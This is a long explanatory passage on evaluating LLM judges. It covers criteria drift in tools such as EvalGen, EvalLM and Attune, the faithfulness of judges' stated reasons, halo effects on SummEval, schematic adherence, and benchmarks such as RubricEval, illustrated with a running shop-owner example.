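In the FINEST example about attitudes in Korea, the justification for the score of 3 describes it as "3 out of 5", although the scale goes up to 7. A 3 is the midpoint of a five-point scale but below the midpoint of a seven-point one. *RealMath-Eval* (2026), which tests judges on students' mathematics, reports a more serious mismatch between feedback and score. In two of its examples, the judge identified the student's key error but still gave too high a score, so a teacher could use the feedback but should not record the score.

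*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* measured such mismatches by having another model check whether each comment supported its verdict. In seven of eight settings, comments supported true-or-false verdicts more often than they supported scores from 0 to 10. Comments also supported the verdict more often when the judge wrote the verdict before the comment, again in seven of eight. But a comment written to justify a verdict can match it without giving the true reason for it.

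### Whether the stated reason is the true one

According to Chehbouni and colleagues, earlier studies of judges' explanations checked at most whether the explanations were coherent or consistent, and none tested whether they gave the real basis for the verdict (faithfulness). Experiments in 2026 tested faithfulness more directly by changing one thing at a time.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) replaced answers written to meet a criterion with answers written to violate it. Qwen2.5-7B, a small and fairly old model, correctly reversed its verdict in only 37.7% of the pairs. When a verdict does not depend on the text's content, a comment that cites the text cannot give the true reason for the verdict.

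Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, kept the texts the same and changed their labels. They had five small open models compare pairs of summaries with equivalent content, one labelled as the work of a language model and the other as the work of an older method. When they swapped the labels and then revealed the correct ones, the models changed their verdicts in 76% to 85% of cases. The labels also influenced some models' explanations when the verdict stayed the same. About 43% of Mistral-7B's explanations leaned towards the label, compared with 10% or fewer for three of the other models.

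Asking the judges to consider one criterion at a time barely helped. Having them first write notes with quotations and then score using only those notes cut the changed verdicts to between 5% and 22%. Part of that drop probably comes from ties, because the judges called most of the equivalent pairs equal with this method. Evalet also extracts passages before rating them, but it does everything in one prompt, and nobody has tested whether its ratings depend only on those passages. Stronger models may be less easily swayed than the small ones in these experiments.

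The shop owner can test a stated reason by replacing "IP67-rated" with plain words and running the judge again. If the description still fails, either the phrase was not the reason or another fault is enough to fail it.

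## EvalGen and how users' criteria change while they grade

The shop owner may not know everything she wants from a description until she has read some drafts. She might write "avoids jargon" as a criterion, then notice after twenty drafts that half of them open with the same sentence. EvalGen, a research tool from 2024, lets users choose judges by how well they match the users' own grades. The people who tried it kept changing their criteria while they graded.

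### EvalLM, which starts from stated criteria

*EvalLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier tool for comparing two versions of a prompt. The user names each criterion and describes it in a sentence or two. GPT-4 then compares the two prompts' outputs on each criterion, explains its judgement, quotes the relevant passages and scores both outputs out of 10. The tool also suggests clearer wording for vague criteria, merges those that overlap and splits those that are too broad. In an example about explaining science to children, it splits "Familiarity" into "Language Simplicity" and "Relatability".

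Twelve people tried EvalLM and also did a similar task by hand. With EvalLM they examined twice as many outputs and needed 59% fewer revisions to reach a prompt they were happy with. These figures measure how much work EvalLM saved, not whether its verdicts were right. Users could compare the verdicts with their own only if they built a set of labelled examples themselves.

Before building EvalLM, Kim and colleagues interviewed eight people who designed prompts. Five of them said they added criteria after seeing outputs, often because of flaws they had not expected. EvalLM therefore let users edit their criteria at any time.

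### How EvalGen chooses a check

Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, built EvalGen around the user's grades. It produces checks, each of which is either a short program or a judge prompt and returns a pass or a fail:

1. GPT-4 reads the prompt that generates the texts and suggests criteria. The user edits, deletes or adds criteria, and decides whether code or a judge should check each one.
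2. GPT-4 writes several candidate checks for each criterion. EvalGen runs them on all the outputs and drops any code that crashes.
3. While this is running, the user gives individual outputs a thumbs up or a thumbs down.
4. For each criterion, EvalGen keeps the candidate that best matches the user's grades.
5. A report card shows how well the chosen checks match the grades, and the user can then run them on the outputs that nobody has graded.

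EvalGen chooses outputs for the user to grade by alternating between those that the candidate checks suggest are bad and those that look fine. When the researchers tried random selection instead, with 16 grades, the quality of the resulting checks varied widely between trials.

Two figures measure the match with the grades. Coverage is the share of bad outputs that the checks fail, and the false failure rate (FFR) is the share of good outputs that they fail. EvalGen combines them into one number, which it calls alignment:

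alignment = 2 × coverage × (1 − FFR) / (coverage + 1 − FFR)

Alignment is the harmonic mean of coverage and 1 − FFR. The ordinary mean of the same two numbers is balanced accuracy. The harmonic mean is much lower than the ordinary mean when the two numbers are far apart. For example, a check that fails every output has a balanced accuracy of 50% but an alignment of 0.

### An example with 20 graded descriptions

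Suppose the shop owner gives 8 of 20 descriptions a thumbs down and the other 12 a thumbs up. GPT-4 has written three candidate checks for jargon.

| Candidate check | Bad ones failed | Good ones failed | Coverage | FFR | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code that looks for a list of banned terms | 4 of 8 | 1 of 12 | 50% | 8% | 0.65 |
| Judge asked whether a first-time buyer would understand the text | 6 of 8 | 2 of 12 | 75% | 17% | 0.79 |
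| Judge asked whether the text has any technical term | 8 of 8 | 6 of 12 | 100% | 50% | 0.67 |

EvalGen would keep the judge with the question about a first-time buyer. If the owner had capped the false failure rate at 10%, only the list of banned terms would qualify.

She also wants a length check. Suppose it fails three of the bad descriptions, including one that the jargon check missed, and one good description that the jargon check had passed. An output fails overall if it fails any check, so the two checks together catch 7 of the 8 bad descriptions and wrongly fail 3 of the 12 good ones. Coverage rises to 88%, the FFR to 25%, and alignment slightly, to 0.81. Adding a check can never lower coverage or the FFR, so a long list of checks tends to fail a lot of good text.

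A thumbs down doesn't record what was wrong. If a description is bad only because it lacks a price, a jargon check that correctly passes it still loses coverage. The sample is also small, so with eight bad descriptions, changing the verdict on one moves coverage by 12.5 percentage points.

Shankar and colleagues tested EvalGen on a task much like the owner's, writing descriptions of 100 Amazon products. They compared it with SPADE, a fully automatic tool that had access to all 100 grades but no user to choose the criteria. EvalGen used only 16 grades. Its four checks caught 73% of the bad descriptions, while SPADE's nine caught 49%, and both sets wrongly failed 39% of the good ones. At those rates EvalGen would block about 56 of the 100 descriptions, including 20 good ones. The comparison slightly favours EvalGen, because the same research team chose its criteria and graded the outputs. On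 a second task, summarising medical records, EvalGen needed fewer checks but did no better than SPADE.

These results are from the GPT-4 era, and a current model would probably write better checks. The researchers' observations of other people using EvalGen depend less on the model.

### Nine practitioners and criteria drift

Nine people who built products with language models each spent up to 40 minutes with EvalGen. The task was to extract up to three well-known people or things from each of 100 tweets and describe each in a sentence. The instructions said not to extract hashtags.

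The participants needed criteria before they could grade, but what they saw while grading led them to change those criteria. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift. Participants added criteria when they came across a new kind of bad output, and they reinterpreted existing criteria. Five of the nine did both.

Two participants, for example, required the extracted items to be proper nouns and at first failed any output with even one exception. After seeing how much the outputs varied, both wanted to require only that most items be proper nouns. The rule about hashtags was ambiguous. If a tweet contained "#Nike", one participant wanted the output to leave out Nike, while another wanted Nike included without the symbol. EvalGen gave both the same code, which checked for the "#" character and matched only the second participant's grades. More grading would not have helped the first participant,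 because every candidate check was based on the same reading of the rule.

One participant twice gave a bad grade to an output they did not think was bad, to stay consistent with earlier grades. At the end, participants rated on a scale from 1 to 7 how well the checks matched their grades. The ratings ranged from 1 to 6, with a median of 4. The researchers attributed low ratings mainly to participants still being unsure of their own criteria.

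### What drift does to reference labels

Meta-evaluation treats the reference labels as correct, but when criteria drift, one set of labels can reflect two standards. Suppose the owner fails three of her first ten descriptions only because they mention lumens. She then decides that lumens are fine, since every rival shop uses them, and grades ten more. A judge that applied her present standard perfectly would match 17 of the 20 labels, or 85%. A judge that was inconsistent about lumens could match more, and EvalGen would select it instead.

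How much she has to redo depends on what she changed and how she recorded her grades. If she labelled each criterion separately, she can add one about repetitive openings and keep her jargon labels. If she gave only a thumbs up or down, she has to recheck every earlier thumbs up against the new criterion. Redefining jargon, as she did with lumens, affects her earlier judgments of jargon either way. Several participants in the EvalGen study asked to grade each criterion separately, though mainly because they found it hard to keep all the criteria in mind at once.

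A new model or a changed prompt can cause the same problem later by producing new faults that the old labels do not cover. Shankar and colleagues suspect that criteria never fully settle. They compare users to teachers who revise a marking scheme as they find common errors, then regrade earlier work. The 40-minute sessions were too short to show whether the changes would have become less frequent over time.

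### Who writes the criteria, and when

EvalGen's users mostly started from criteria that GPT-4 had suggested, and eight of the nine were pleased with them. But their task, extracting names from tweets, takes no special expertise. Li, Cui and colleagues (2023) had earlier found, in *Exploring the Reliability of Large Language Models as Customized Evaluators*, that the value of such suggestions varied greatly by task. Experts approved over half of GPT-3.5's criteria for answering questions and writing stories, but deleted 75% of those for mathematics problems and 79% of those for a mixed set of everyday instructions. GPT-3.5 also left out some obvious criteria, such as conciseness when the task was to write a brief description.

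*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2026) compared criteria from ten experts (dietitians and mathematics teachers), ten lay users and five models released in 2023 and 2024. All three groups wrote criteria based on the task alone, then added to or revised them based on three outputs.

For a question about breakfast cereals, one dietitian required less than 20% of the daily value for added sugar and at least 10% for fibre and protein. A lay user wanted every ingredient listed. A model generated a criterion requiring a detailed assessment of the added sugar and its potential impact. That criterion mostly restates the question, whereas the dietitian's criteria give a judge numbers to check. The models had only minimal instructions, so better prompting might have produced more specific criteria.

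Reading the outputs changed the criteria people wrote. The dietitians had no criteria about whether the answer was understandable at first, but wrote an average of 4.2 afterwards. Some new criteria addressed real faults, as when one dietitian ruled out the paleo diet and carb cycling after seeing an answer that recommended them. Other new criteria only described what an answer already did. When one answer opened by saying that a cereal was a poor choice, a dietitian made it a requirement to say so right away. Models also added criteria that described the outputs, but unlike the people, they did not add criteria for things that were missing or wrong.

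Szymanski and colleagues therefore ask how much of this is genuine drift and how much is overfitting, where criteria become too closely tied to the few outputs people saw. They recommend that experts write their criteria before reading any outputs and, if there is money for it, return later to look for errors and omissions. Lay users can contribute during ordinary usability testing. The study did not test whether writing criteria in this order leads to more accurate verdicts.

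### Attune: criteria from comparisons, corrections by example

Attune, which three of EvalGen's authors helped build, takes the opposite approach and derives the criteria from the texts. In *Who's Keeping Score?*, Chopra, Shankar and colleagues (2026) first have GPT-4.1 compare many pairs of texts and give reasons for each preference. Attune merges the reasons into a list of criteria. It then scores the texts so that the scores contradict as few of the comparisons as possible, and summarises the result as rules. For simulated casualties, a rule for one severity level might combine slow capillary refill with an altered mental state.

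In Attune, users correct scores instead of writing a better prompt. If a user drags a patient from level 1 to level 3, Attune keeps that score and recalculates the others based on it. Users can also edit a rule, add or remove criteria, set how many texts should get each score, or describe a change in words.

Chopra and colleagues compared Attune with a tool that automatically rewrites the judge's prompt. The table shows the share of 86 simulated casualties that each method placed at the same level as clinicians did.

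| Information supplied | Prompt rewriting | Attune |
|---|---|---|
| Task description only | 36% | 60% |
| One example for each score | 46% | 63% |
| Written guidelines | 78% | 86% |

Attune was ahead throughout, but most of its lead with examples was there without them. The examples added only three points, while the written guidelines added 26, so someone who can already state the rules should probably do so. They would also have to match those rules to Attune's criteria by hand, as the researchers did.

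Eight experts in fields such as medicine, law and teaching then used Attune. They checked the criteria near the start, added or deleted a few, and rarely went back to them. One explained that it is easy to be too harsh on the first few essays with a rubric written in advance, or with none. The small number of changes seems to contradict criteria drift, but the experts started with a list drawn from the whole collection, so fewer surprises were left. They also spent most of the session adjusting scores and rules, which can change what a criterion means in practice without changing its name. Some may have accepted the list because it looked thorough. Chopra and colleagues warn that criteria and rules can make scores look more objective than they are, because they come from a model's stated reasons for its preferences, which may not be its true reasons.

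Attune can also find only qualities that some of the texts have. If none of the shop's descriptions gives washing instructions, comparing them won't produce a criterion that requires such instructions, and the owner would have to think of it herself.

### Learning criteria from comments

Many organisations already have a record of what their reviewers care about in the margin comments on past drafts. *Feedback-to-Rubrics* (Yoshida, Kuroki and colleagues, 2026) turns such comments into a rubric. One model drafts the rubric from past comments. Another uses it to predict what the reviewer wrote about each marked passage, and a judge scores each prediction from 0 to 10 against the real comment. Where predictions score low, the method revises the rubric, for example by adding a criterion or splitting one that is too broad. It repeats this for ten rounds and keeps the version that gives the best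 predictions on a separate set of comments.

For research proposals, the rubric grew from five items to nine. The new items included one about literature reviews that list papers without comparing them, and another described when the reviewer gives praise. Across nine tasks, the average score was 2.90 without a rubric, 4.66 with the first draft and 4.93 with the final version. Most of the benefit therefore came from having any rubric drawn from the comments.

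Only two of the nine tasks used comments from real reviewers, and the gains on those two were much smaller. The final rubric raised the score from 3.00 to 3.42 on research proposals, which is within the variation between runs, and from 7.98 to 8.71 on student essays. On the other seven tasks, where a model had written the comments from an existing rubric, the average gain was about 2.5 points. A rubric is easier to recover when one certainly exists, whereas real reviewers may apply several standards, or one that has changed since their earliest comments. The method would blend the old and new standards into a single rubric.

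### The same idea, three weeks later

If people's standards change, they should give the same text different grades on different days. Zhang, Wang and Chen tested this in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025). They had 63 researchers rate research ideas in two rounds, a median of 23 days apart. Each round had six ideas from a language model and one written by people. The human idea was the same both times, though the participants did not know it would be repeated.

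The average rating of the repeated idea rose by 0.44 points on a scale from 0 to 10. This is weak evidence of drift, despite the paper's title, because the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.12 to 1.01, which includes zero. There is stronger evidence that individuals were inconsistent. Agreement between a person's two ratings was only moderate (an intraclass correlation of 0.59, where 1 is perfect), and one person's rating would have to move by about 4.4 points before anyone could be confident that the change was more than noise. The importance participants gave to qualities such as originality and clarity did not change detectably.

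Between rounds, Zhang and colleagues tuned a judge to the first set of ratings and used it to select ideas for the second. The new selection scored 0.29 points higher, but the one idea that each person rated in both rounds also rose, by 0.44 points. Without that repeated idea, the researchers could easily have reported a gain. Subtracting its rise gives a corrected difference of −0.16, with an interval from −0.77 to 0.45. The tuning may still have helped a little, since a single repeated idea per person is a noisy measure of how ratings shifted between rounds.

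### Redoing the labels or holding the criteria fixed

The two EvalGen participants who relaxed their rule from "all" to "most" may have learned what they really wanted, or they may have lowered their standard to suit what the model could do. Their grades look the same either way, but the remedies are opposite. If people are learning what they want, their early labels are out of date and they should redo them. If they are grading inconsistently or lowering their standard to suit the model, rewriting the criteria makes those errors part of the test, and keeping the criteria fixed prevents this.

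The EvalGen study is good evidence that first drafts of criteria are incomplete, and carelessness doesn't easily explain the ambiguity about "#Nike". The ratings of research ideas are better evidence of plain inconsistency, since the scales were fixed and the participants' priorities held steady. Both problems probably occur in any long grading session.

Whether a price is correct or a diet is safe does not depend on what the model tends to write, so someone who knows the subject should set these criteria before reading any outputs. Tone and readability are more a matter of taste, and people often discover what they like by reading outputs.

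The shop owner could therefore treat her first 20 grades as practice, use them to revise her written criteria, and then grade the same 20 descriptions again without looking at her old grades. If the changed grades all involve lumens, her rule has changed and she should discard the old labels. If grades go up and down with no pattern, new wording will not help much, and she would do better to grade each description twice or ask a colleague to grade them too. She should then keep the criteria fixed while she tests judges, using descriptions she did not use to write the criteria. If she later changes a criterion halfway through comparing two models, she has to grade both models' descriptions again, because the difference between their results may only reflect the change in her standard.

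## The SummEval tests of whether judges keep criteria apart

Suppose the shop owner's judge scores each description for spelling, plain language and accuracy, and a description with several misspelt words gets a low score for all three. Either the description really has all three kinds of fault, or the misspellings have also lowered the other two scores, which shouldn't depend on spelling. The second case is a halo effect, in which one impression of a text affects every score. A judge with a strong halo effect may still pick out the better descriptions, but the owner can't tell from its separate scores what to fix.

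### Four ratings for every summary

Much of the research on this problem uses SummEval, the dataset of news summaries on which Liu and colleagues tested G-Eval. It contains 1,600 summaries, which 16 systems wrote for the same 100 articles. Three experts and five crowd workers rated each summary from 1 to 5 on four criteria:

- Coherence: the sentences fit together as a whole.
- Consistency: the facts agree with the article.
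- Fluency: the individual sentences are well written.
- Relevance: the summary covers the important content.

SummEval's experts and crowd workers hardly agree with each other. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, found correlations of only 0.01 to 0.07 between the two groups' average scores. Scores from Qwen2.5-32B, used as a judge, correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts' but at no more than 0.07 with the crowd workers'. The crowd workers did agree with one another, so their ratings are not random. Expertise may not fully explain the difference, because the experts saw each other's first-round scores before rating a second time. *SummEval* relies on the experts' ratings, as do most later studies.

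### Scores that rise and fall together

Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, had GPT-3.5 rate the summaries on one criterion at a time. Its scores for one criterion sometimes matched the experts' scores for a different criterion better than their scores for the same one, as with fluency and relevance. Its scores on the four criteria were also more strongly correlated with each other than the experts' were. When asked about one criterion, GPT-3.5 sometimes commented on others in its explanation.

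GPT-4 agreed with the experts more than GPT-3.5 did (an average correlation of 0.63, compared with 0.52), but its scores on the four criteria seemed even more alike. Prometheus agreed least, at 0.34, and also confused the criteria. All three models are now outdated.

Scores on different criteria can correlate even when the judge makes no error, because a careful writer usually gets both the grammar and the facts right. According to Narayanan, the experts' own scores on different criteria have an average correlation of 0.44.

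The judge's higher correlations could also come from having less random error. Random error hides part of the true correlation between two scores:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of score 1 × reliability of score 2)

A reliability of 1 means a score has no random error. Narayanan estimates the reliability of the three experts' average score at 0.79 for coherence and 0.71 for relevance. Random error lowers the observed correlation, so if the true correlation between those criteria were 0.80, the experts' scores would correlate at about 0.60. Hu and colleagues averaged 20 answers from the model for each score, which removes much of its random error, so the model's scores might correlate at nearly 0.80 even if it did not confuse the two criteria.

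An experiment can rule out both explanations by changing one quality of a text and leaving the others alone. If the score for plain language falls when only the spelling has changed, the reason can't be that good spellers also write plainly.

### Damaging one quality at a time

Hu and colleagues ran such an experiment on 1,000 other texts, which included summaries, paraphrases and descriptions of data. GPT-4 had written or improved most of them, so they started with scores close to 5. The researchers then made 18 damaged versions of each text, using GPT-4 for 14 kinds of damage and simple rules for the other four.

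In one original text, Josh wants a tablet, Brian prefers other brands to Apple, and Josh plans to phone him after work. One damaged version contains misspelt words, another swaps the first and last sentences, and a third has Brian calling Apple the best brand. GPT-3.5 scored the originals and the damaged versions on 11 criteria. The table shows the average drop in score for some of these criteria.

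| Damage | Criterion it should lower | Drop on that criterion | Drop for grammar | Drop for coherence | Drop for informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling mistakes | Grammar | 3.65 | 3.65 | 1.16 | 0.61 |
| Facts that conflict with the source | Non-contradiction | 3.68 | 2.78 | 2.91 | 2.52 |
| Invented details | Non-hallucination | 2.17 | 0.41 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Sentences in the wrong order | Coherence | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
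| A missing sentence | Informativeness | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.11 |

Conflicting facts lowered a text's grammar score by nearly three points, out of a possible four, although the grammar was still fine. Invented details lowered the unrelated scores much less. GPT-3.5 also barely lowered its coherence score when sentences were in the wrong order, although it should have.

Each kind of damage mostly affected only the criteria it was meant to affect. Forty annotators checked a sample, and when they had detailed definitions, their judgments about which criteria each kind affects matched the researchers' expectations 94.4% of the time. But much of the damage was severe, with misspellings in every sentence, so these figures may overstate what happens with an ordinary draft.

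GPT-4 was better than GPT-3.5 at detecting the intended damage but worse at keeping it from affecting its scores on other criteria. Prometheus was the worst at both.

### Whether more detailed instructions help

Hu and colleagues tried to fix this by telling the judge to consider only the stated criterion, but saw only slight, unstable improvements. They also had the model list faults before scoring, check its own assessment, or read the definitions of the other criteria, but none of these worked reliably. The same oversensitivity to grammar and contradictions appeared even when the prompt contained no criterion, which suggests that the models judged text this way by default.

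Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluator*, tested how much detail a judge needs in its prompt to agree with people. They used eight datasets, including SummEval, with 34 criteria in total. One prompt asked only for a quality score, another added the name of the criterion, and a third also defined it and described each score level. The table shows average correlations with human scores.

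| Judge | Quality only | Name of the criterion | Full rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.414 | 0.468 | 0.469 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.299 | 0.349 | 0.367 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.256 | 0.294 | 0.352 |
| Phi-3 Medium | 0.324 | 0.367 | 0.334 |

These models are also outdated. Naming the criterion helped all four, but the full rubric added almost nothing for GPT-4 Turbo and made Phi-3 worse.

The researchers also tested perplexity, which measures how unpredictable a text is to a language model. It uses no instructions, so a text has the same perplexity whatever the criterion. On SummEval, perplexity had an average correlation of 0.408 with the human scores, compared with 0.376 for judges using the full rubric. The comparison is rough because the perplexity average leaves out the GPT models. Still, a measure that gives a text the same score for fluency and relevance did at least as well as judges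 given definitions of both, so a good correlation on SummEval doesn't show that a judge can distinguish the two.

Detailed rubrics probably matter more for unusual criteria. On one set of stories, the full rubric raised the average correlation from 0.273 to 0.340. A model can roughly interpret "fluency" without a definition, but the rubric has to state that the shop owner accepts lumens and rejects "IP67-rated". Attune, too, gained most from written guidelines.

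### Whether the overall verdict follows from the criteria

Many judges give an overall verdict after scoring each criterion. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, measured how well the criterion scores explain that verdict, which they call schematic adherence. They used Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult questions from Chatbot Arena. The judge compared each answer with a baseline model's answer on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and then gave an overall verdict. The researchers fitted a formula to the results:

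overall = b₀ + b₁ × correctness + b₂ × completeness + … + b₅ × style + error

They also fitted a version with the square of each score and the product of each pair of scores. The table shows the share of the variation in the overall verdicts that the better formula did not explain.

| Judge | Unexplained variation |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 26.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44.6% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 51.9% |
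| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 60.0–60.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 70.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 87.4–90.5% |

Feuer and colleagues conclude that many judges do not follow their rubrics. But a judge can follow its rubric perfectly and still leave a lot of the variation in its verdicts unexplained. Suppose it passes a text only if the text meets all five yes-or-no criteria, and each text has an independent 50% chance of meeting each one. The formula with squares and products would explain only 48% of the variation, because the verdict depends on all five criteria at once.

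That kind of rule is probably not the main reason for the high figures. In this example, adding the products raises the explained share from 16% to 48%, but in the real data the squares and products added only two to four percentage points.

A better check is to compare the overall verdicts on answers with identical criterion scores. If those verdicts differ, no formula based on the scores can explain the difference. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of sycophancy in Gemini models, includes a simpler version of this check. A linear formula based on one judge's verdict on whether a response refused the request explained 39.7% of the variation in that judge's sycophancy scores, and no formula based on that verdict could have explained more than 41.5%. Non-linear use of the verdict therefore accounted for almost none of the remaining variation. The same check on Arena-Hard Auto would need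 far more answers, because five criteria with five levels each have 3,125 possible combinations of scores.

The prompt may also have contributed to the unexplained variation, because it told judges to decide how much each criterion should matter for each task. A judge following it might give style more weight for a poem than for a proof, and a single set of weights could not fit both. But most pairs of criteria had correlations above 0.93. If the scores for individual answers were that similar, changing the weights would hardly change the verdict.

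Some of DeepSeek's unexplained variation probably came from missing scores. When the software could not find a score in the judge's answer, it recorded a tie. Without reasoning, this happened for 13% to 17% of DeepSeek's scores, but for only 0.06% of GPT-4o mini's. Missing scores can't be the only cause, though, because QwQ's unexplained variation stayed at about 60% whether 5% or less than 1% of its scores were missing.

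The figures show that a fixed formula predicts these judges' overall verdicts poorly, but they do not show why. A later paper, *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar, 2026), treats the unexplained variation as a bias and limits its effect by compressing the scores and adding random noise. If a judge had sensibly changed how it weighted the criteria from task to task, this would remove useful information.

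The problem is much smaller when the verdicts are used to rank models. Feuer and colleagues found that the criterion scores explained 99.8% of the variation in their rankings. They warn that the ranking method hides uncertainty, but averaging over 500 questions also cancels many random errors. The shop owner needs to know which individual descriptions to fix, so she can ignore the judge's overall verdict and calculate her own from the criterion scores. She would still have to decide what to do when one draft is clearer and another is more complete.

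### Halo in essay marking

Teachers and examiners show halo effects too, so it's fair to compare LLM judges with trained people. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, planned such a comparison before collecting the data. Twelve judges, including Claude Opus 4.6, marked 977 Portuguese essays on five competencies.

To separate halo from real quality, Sunkavalli estimated each essay's expected mark for each competency from the essay's quality, the judge's severity and the competency's difficulty. The halo measure is the correlation between competencies in how far the actual marks fall above or below the expected ones. It is high if, for example, essays that get a higher mark than expected for grammar also tend to get a higher mark than expected for argument.

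The judges averaged 0.26 on this measure and trained human markers 0.15, a difference just above the planned margin of 0.10. But the human markers had scored English essays with a different rubric. When Sunkavalli had the judges mark the same essays on the same traits, the result reversed.

| English essays | Judges (median) | The two human markers |
|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
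| Set 8 | 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

Sunkavalli considers the question unresolved, partly because the second comparison was not in the original plan. Scores also depend heavily on how the measure is calculated, since the same human markers scored between 0.00 and 0.26 in the first analysis. So there is no good evidence that these judges have a stronger halo than trained markers, though they may still have one.

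Asking about each competency in a separate call reduced the median halo from 0.31 to 0.16 in a test with six cheaper judges and 125 essays. This takes five calls per essay instead of one, and a weaker halo doesn't guarantee more accurate marks. Separate calls also don't fully solve the problem, because the judges in the 2024 study scored one criterion at a time and still confused the criteria.

### Small edits that should change the verdict

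A judge that ignores irrelevant changes may also ignore relevant ones. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, tested judges on both kinds of change by making small edits to single claims. The criterion was whether a scientific claim goes further than its evidence. Suppose the evidence supports the claim that a method may improve performance in one river basin. Changing "this basin" to "all basins" widens the claim's scope, while removing "may" makes it stronger. Harmless edits changed only the format, tone or word order.

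Three annotators compared the versions without knowing the purpose of each edit. The researchers kept 342 edits that a majority judged to have the intended effect. They dropped two kinds of harmless edit that made the text longer, because the annotators could not agree on whether the extra words changed the claim.

Seven judges kept the same verdict on 94.5% of harmless edits, but changed it on only 31.9% of the edits that should have changed it. Edits that widened a claim's scope changed the verdict more often than edits that strengthened its wording, by an average of 12 percentage points. For example, extending a claim to a new domain changed 44.5% of verdicts, while removing a hedge such as "may" changed 21.0%.

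The 31.9% depends partly on the cut-offs that the researchers chose for the judges' graded scores. They set these so that at least 90% of verdicts stayed the same after harmless edits. Other cut-offs would catch more real changes but also cause more false alarms. The annotators also saw both versions side by side, which makes small changes easier to spot, so the test doesn't show how often people would notice them when judging one version at a time.

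These judges were much better than GPT-3.5 at ignoring irrelevant changes, although new formatting is a milder change than misspellings in every sentence. Their main weakness was missing relevant changes. If "splash-resistant" became "waterproof" in a draft, a judge checking for exaggerated claims could easily miss the change.

### Predicting verdicts from the rubric alone

The wording of a criterion is sometimes enough to predict the verdict. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* tested this on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by doctors. The researchers trained a small classifier on the criteria and the verdicts of Qwen2.5-7B, without showing it the answers. It predicted new verdicts with a balanced accuracy of 80% to 88%, depending on which model had written the answers. Criteria that led to a "no" were longer on average and more often contained words such as "not"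 and "fail".

This doesn't prove that the judge ignored the answers, because some criteria are harder to meet. If the shop owner required battery life at three different temperatures, almost every draft would fail, and anyone who saw the criterion could predict most of even a perfect judge's verdicts. A better test would be whether the criterion's wording predicts the judge's mistakes, which requires reference labels.

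The researchers therefore reversed each criterion and kept the answer the same. The judge's verdict flipped for only 17% of Gemma's answers and 32% of Llama's. In most of the other cases, the judge failed the answer on both the original criterion and its opposite. Failing both can be correct, since an answer that mentions no dose meets neither "recommends the right dose" nor "recommends a wrong dose".

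A better test is to change the answer and keep the criterion the same. The experiment described earlier did this, and the judge got both verdicts wrong in 17.8% of pairs, passing the answer written to violate the criterion and failing the one written to meet it. Item difficulty cannot explain these errors, but some of the generated answers may have been faulty. A current model may do better.

The shop owner can run a similar test on her own judge with ten descriptions that pass every criterion. She makes two versions of each, one without the price and one with a plain phrase replaced by jargon, and asks a colleague to check that nothing else has changed. Removing the price should change only the verdict on the price, and adding jargon should change only the verdict on plain language. If other verdicts change too, she can put each criterion in a separate prompt and repeat the test. If the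 expected verdict doesn't change, she should first make the criterion more specific or try a stronger model, because separate prompts may not help.

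## RubricEval and the accuracy of yes-or-no verdicts on single criteria

A test with ten edited descriptions can show the shop owner whether her judge detects a missing price, but it is too small to measure how often the judge's verdicts are right. Researchers have measured this on thousands of yes-or-no verdicts, each on one text and one criterion. Accuracy ranges from barely better than guessing to about the level of trained people, depending on the judge, the length of the text and how the researchers chose the criteria.

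### From one broad score to a checklist

To decide whether a product description is good, a judge must first decide what "good" means and how much each fault matters. Answering "Does it include the price?" requires far less interpretation. In CheckEval, a method from 2024, people break a broad criterion such as fluency into yes-or-no questions, and the share of "yes" answers becomes the score. In TICK, also from 2024, a language model writes two to eight questions for each new request.

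Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2025), in *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?*, tested whether such checklists bring a judge's overall verdict closer to people's. GPT-4o wrote checklists in six different ways, and eight judges, all now outdated, used them only when their repeated verdicts were inconsistent. The checklists significantly improved agreement with people in 20 of the 48 combinations of judge and checklist type when judges chose the better of two answers, but in none when they scored single answers from 1 to 5. The scoring test was small (250 answers), and the human annotators agreed only moderately with each other.

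The researchers reviewed 102 checklist questions whose removal had brought a judge's scores closer to people's, and found more than 85% of them usable. A fair question can still lower agreement with people's overall scores if they gave that point little weight. Researchers need a label for each question to check whether a judge answers it correctly.

### How RubricEval labelled disputed verdicts

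*RubricEval*, from March 2026, has 3,486 such labels. Each item consists of an instruction, a response and one criterion, and the judge decides whether the response meets the criterion. The criteria come from six existing benchmarks, where people had written or checked them. One criterion is that the response fits the persona of a painfully shy 11-year-old girl. Nine open models wrote the responses, and the researchers planted no faults in them.

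Other models then supplied the labels:

1. Four models (DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5) each judged all the criteria for a response in one call. The researchers discarded every criterion on which the four agreed.
2. The same four models judged each remaining criterion in a separate call and gave reasons. If they now agreed, their verdict became the label. These 2,034 items form the easy part.
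3. If they still disagreed, o3 and DeepSeek-R1 read their reasons, and each gave a verdict. The 1,452 items on which those two agreed form the hard part, and the researchers discarded the rest.

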